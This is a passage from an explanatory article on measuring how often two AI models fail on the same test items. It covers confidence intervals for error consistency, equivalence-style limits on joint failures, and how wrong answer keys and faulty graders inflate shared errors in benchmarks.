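Researchers have often reported error consistency, which is kappa calculated on correctness records, without a confidence interval. Cohen published a formula for kappa's interval, but Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann noted in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that later work had shown it to be wrong, so they simulated independent observers instead. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend the bootstrap, which draws N items at random from the N test items, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

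Suppose two models are equally accurate, and on each item model 2 copies model 1's result with probability c and otherwise succeeds or fails independently. Kappa then equals c. In the example above, a test with no joint failures cannot rule out that model 2 copies model 1's result on 29% of items.

Klein and colleagues used this copying process to simulate classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5. Even with 400 items, the intervals were about 0.2 wide, and they were wider for classifiers that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of about 75%, no higher than 90%. They say the same considerations apply to CAPA, the measure that Goel and colleagues derived from error consistency.

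They then reanalyzed a comparison of 52 image classifiers with people. The reanalysis supported the main finding that people's errors were more consistent with other people's than with the classifiers', but the ranking of the classifiers was much less certain. In Brain-Score, a benchmark that includes the same kind of comparison, any of the top ten models except the first could have ranked second.

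The bootstrap gives misleading intervals when the test data contain no joint failures. Every resample then also has none, so the interval for the joint failure rate runs from 0 to 0, and the interval for ρ lies entirely below zero. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the models fail together less often than independent models would. The exact interval and a second method from Klein and colleagues do not have this problem. The second method tests for independence by simulating many pairs of independent models with plausible accuracies and counting how often their kappa is further from zero than the observed one.

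Kappa can also be zero because there is too little data. Klein and colleagues prove that it is always zero if one model makes errors on the test and the other makes none, and undefined if neither makes any. In the first case, kappa has the value that indicates independence, although the test contains no information about how the models' failures overlap.

### Setting a limit on joint failures

Failing to reject independence does not establish it. Suppose a researcher tests two models on 1,000 items and rejects independence only if they fail together on at least two. If each model has a 1% error rate and they fail together ten times as often as independent models would, they would still pass 74% of the time. Dependent pairs would pass even more often on a smaller test set, so treating a pass as evidence of independence gives researchers an incentive to collect less data.

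It is better to state in advance the highest acceptable joint failure rate and require evidence that the true rate is lower. Equivalence tests in medicine work in much the same way: a small study leaves a wide interval and therefore fails. Suppose the limit is 0.05%, five times the independent rate for two models with 1% error rates. The exact interval determines how many items the test needs for each number of joint failures it allows:

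| Joint failures allowed | Items needed | Chance that an independent pair passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 87% |
| 3 | 15,500 | 93% |

A pair whose true joint failure rate is 0.05% or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. The researcher has to choose a row before looking at the results, because adding items until the pair passes would raise that chance.

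If the error rates are 1%, passing the test shows that ρ is probably below about 0.04. No finite test could prove that the failures are exactly independent. For someone relying on two models, the limit on joint failures is more useful, because it applies whether or not the failures are independent.

### Wrong answer keys

A larger test set doesn't help if the answer key has errors, which make accurate models appear to share mistakes. Suppose two models have real error rates of 1% and independent failures, and both answer correctly on all items with a wrong key:

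| Items with a wrong key | Measured error rate | Measured joint failure rate | Measured ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.01% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 5.01% | 0.83 |

If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, the measured joint failure rate rises by one percentage point, to about 100 times its true value. Even if only 0.1% are wrong, the measured rate cannot meet the 0.05% limit.

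Published error rates for benchmarks are usually well above 1%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centered language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors. Its own audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 benchmark items, with rates from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged about 5% of 19,164 items as probably mislabeled, and 32% in the worst subset. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or having no single best answer.

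Joint failures contain a much higher share of wrong labels than the test as a whole. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using labels that people had since redone from scratch:

| Images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 classifier got wrong | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers got wrong | 61% |

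On 3.8% of the images, all 66 classifiers were marked wrong. For 71% of these images, at least one classifier had named something that was in the image. Counting those answers as correct would reduce the share of images that every classifier got wrong to about 1.1%.

Automatic graders can have the same effect as a wrong answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but not "4.00". Chen found that an early grading program had misjudged models that gave long answers, changing one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases were faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading,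 and the other four were errors by the model.

Some shared failures are real errors by the models rather than mistakes in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flags items on which stronger models are more likely to disagree with the key, but the same pattern appears when weak models guess and strong ones all choose a tempting wrong option, so the models' answers alone can't distinguish the two cases. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9% of questions in MMStar, a test for models that read images, every usable answer from its three models was the same and contradicted the key. Those questions are worth reviewing, but 8.9% is not the key's error rate. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports checking three science questions by hand and finding independent support for a wrong key in only one.

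In one study of rough numerical estimates, wrong answer keys explained very little of the models' error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its answer keys as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. Wrong keys matter most when real failures are rare, and these models had many real errors to share because they were often wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

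Accurate models have few joint failures, so checking the failures by hand is easier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, reviewed questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys in a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions.

Such a review can only lower the measured joint failure rate, because it misses items on which both models match a wrong answer key. *Jais 3* reports that its audit can't detect faults in items that all its selected models answer correctly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found a model that agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels on one type of benchmark, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because it had trained on overlapping data. Two models that had learned the same wrong key would fail together and be marked right. To estimate how often this happens,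 a researcher also needs to check a random sample of the items that both models apparently got right.

### Results apply only to the kind of items tested

The exact interval assumes the test items are independent random draws from the inputs the models will face. Many benchmarks contain several versions of the same question. If 1,000 items consist of 100 questions in ten versions each, and a model gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the test has only 100 independent items. With no joint failures, the upper limit is then 3% instead of 0.3%.

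The interval also doesn't cover kinds of input that the test left out. Suppose two models fail together on 0.01% of items of the kinds tested, but on half the items of another kind that makes up 1% of real use. Their joint failure rate in use is about 0.51%, and testing more items of the original kinds wouldn't reveal it. Even a change of format can matter, as it did when Chen removed the answer options from science questions.

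This limits how much data a researcher can save by using harder items. At the 75% accuracy that Klein and colleagues recommend, independent models would fail together on about 62 of 1,000 items, enough for a precise estimate. But that estimate may not apply to the easier items that make up most real use. Hard test sets can also have worse labels, especially if their creators selected items that existing models got wrong. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built this way, had no correct label among the accepted answers.
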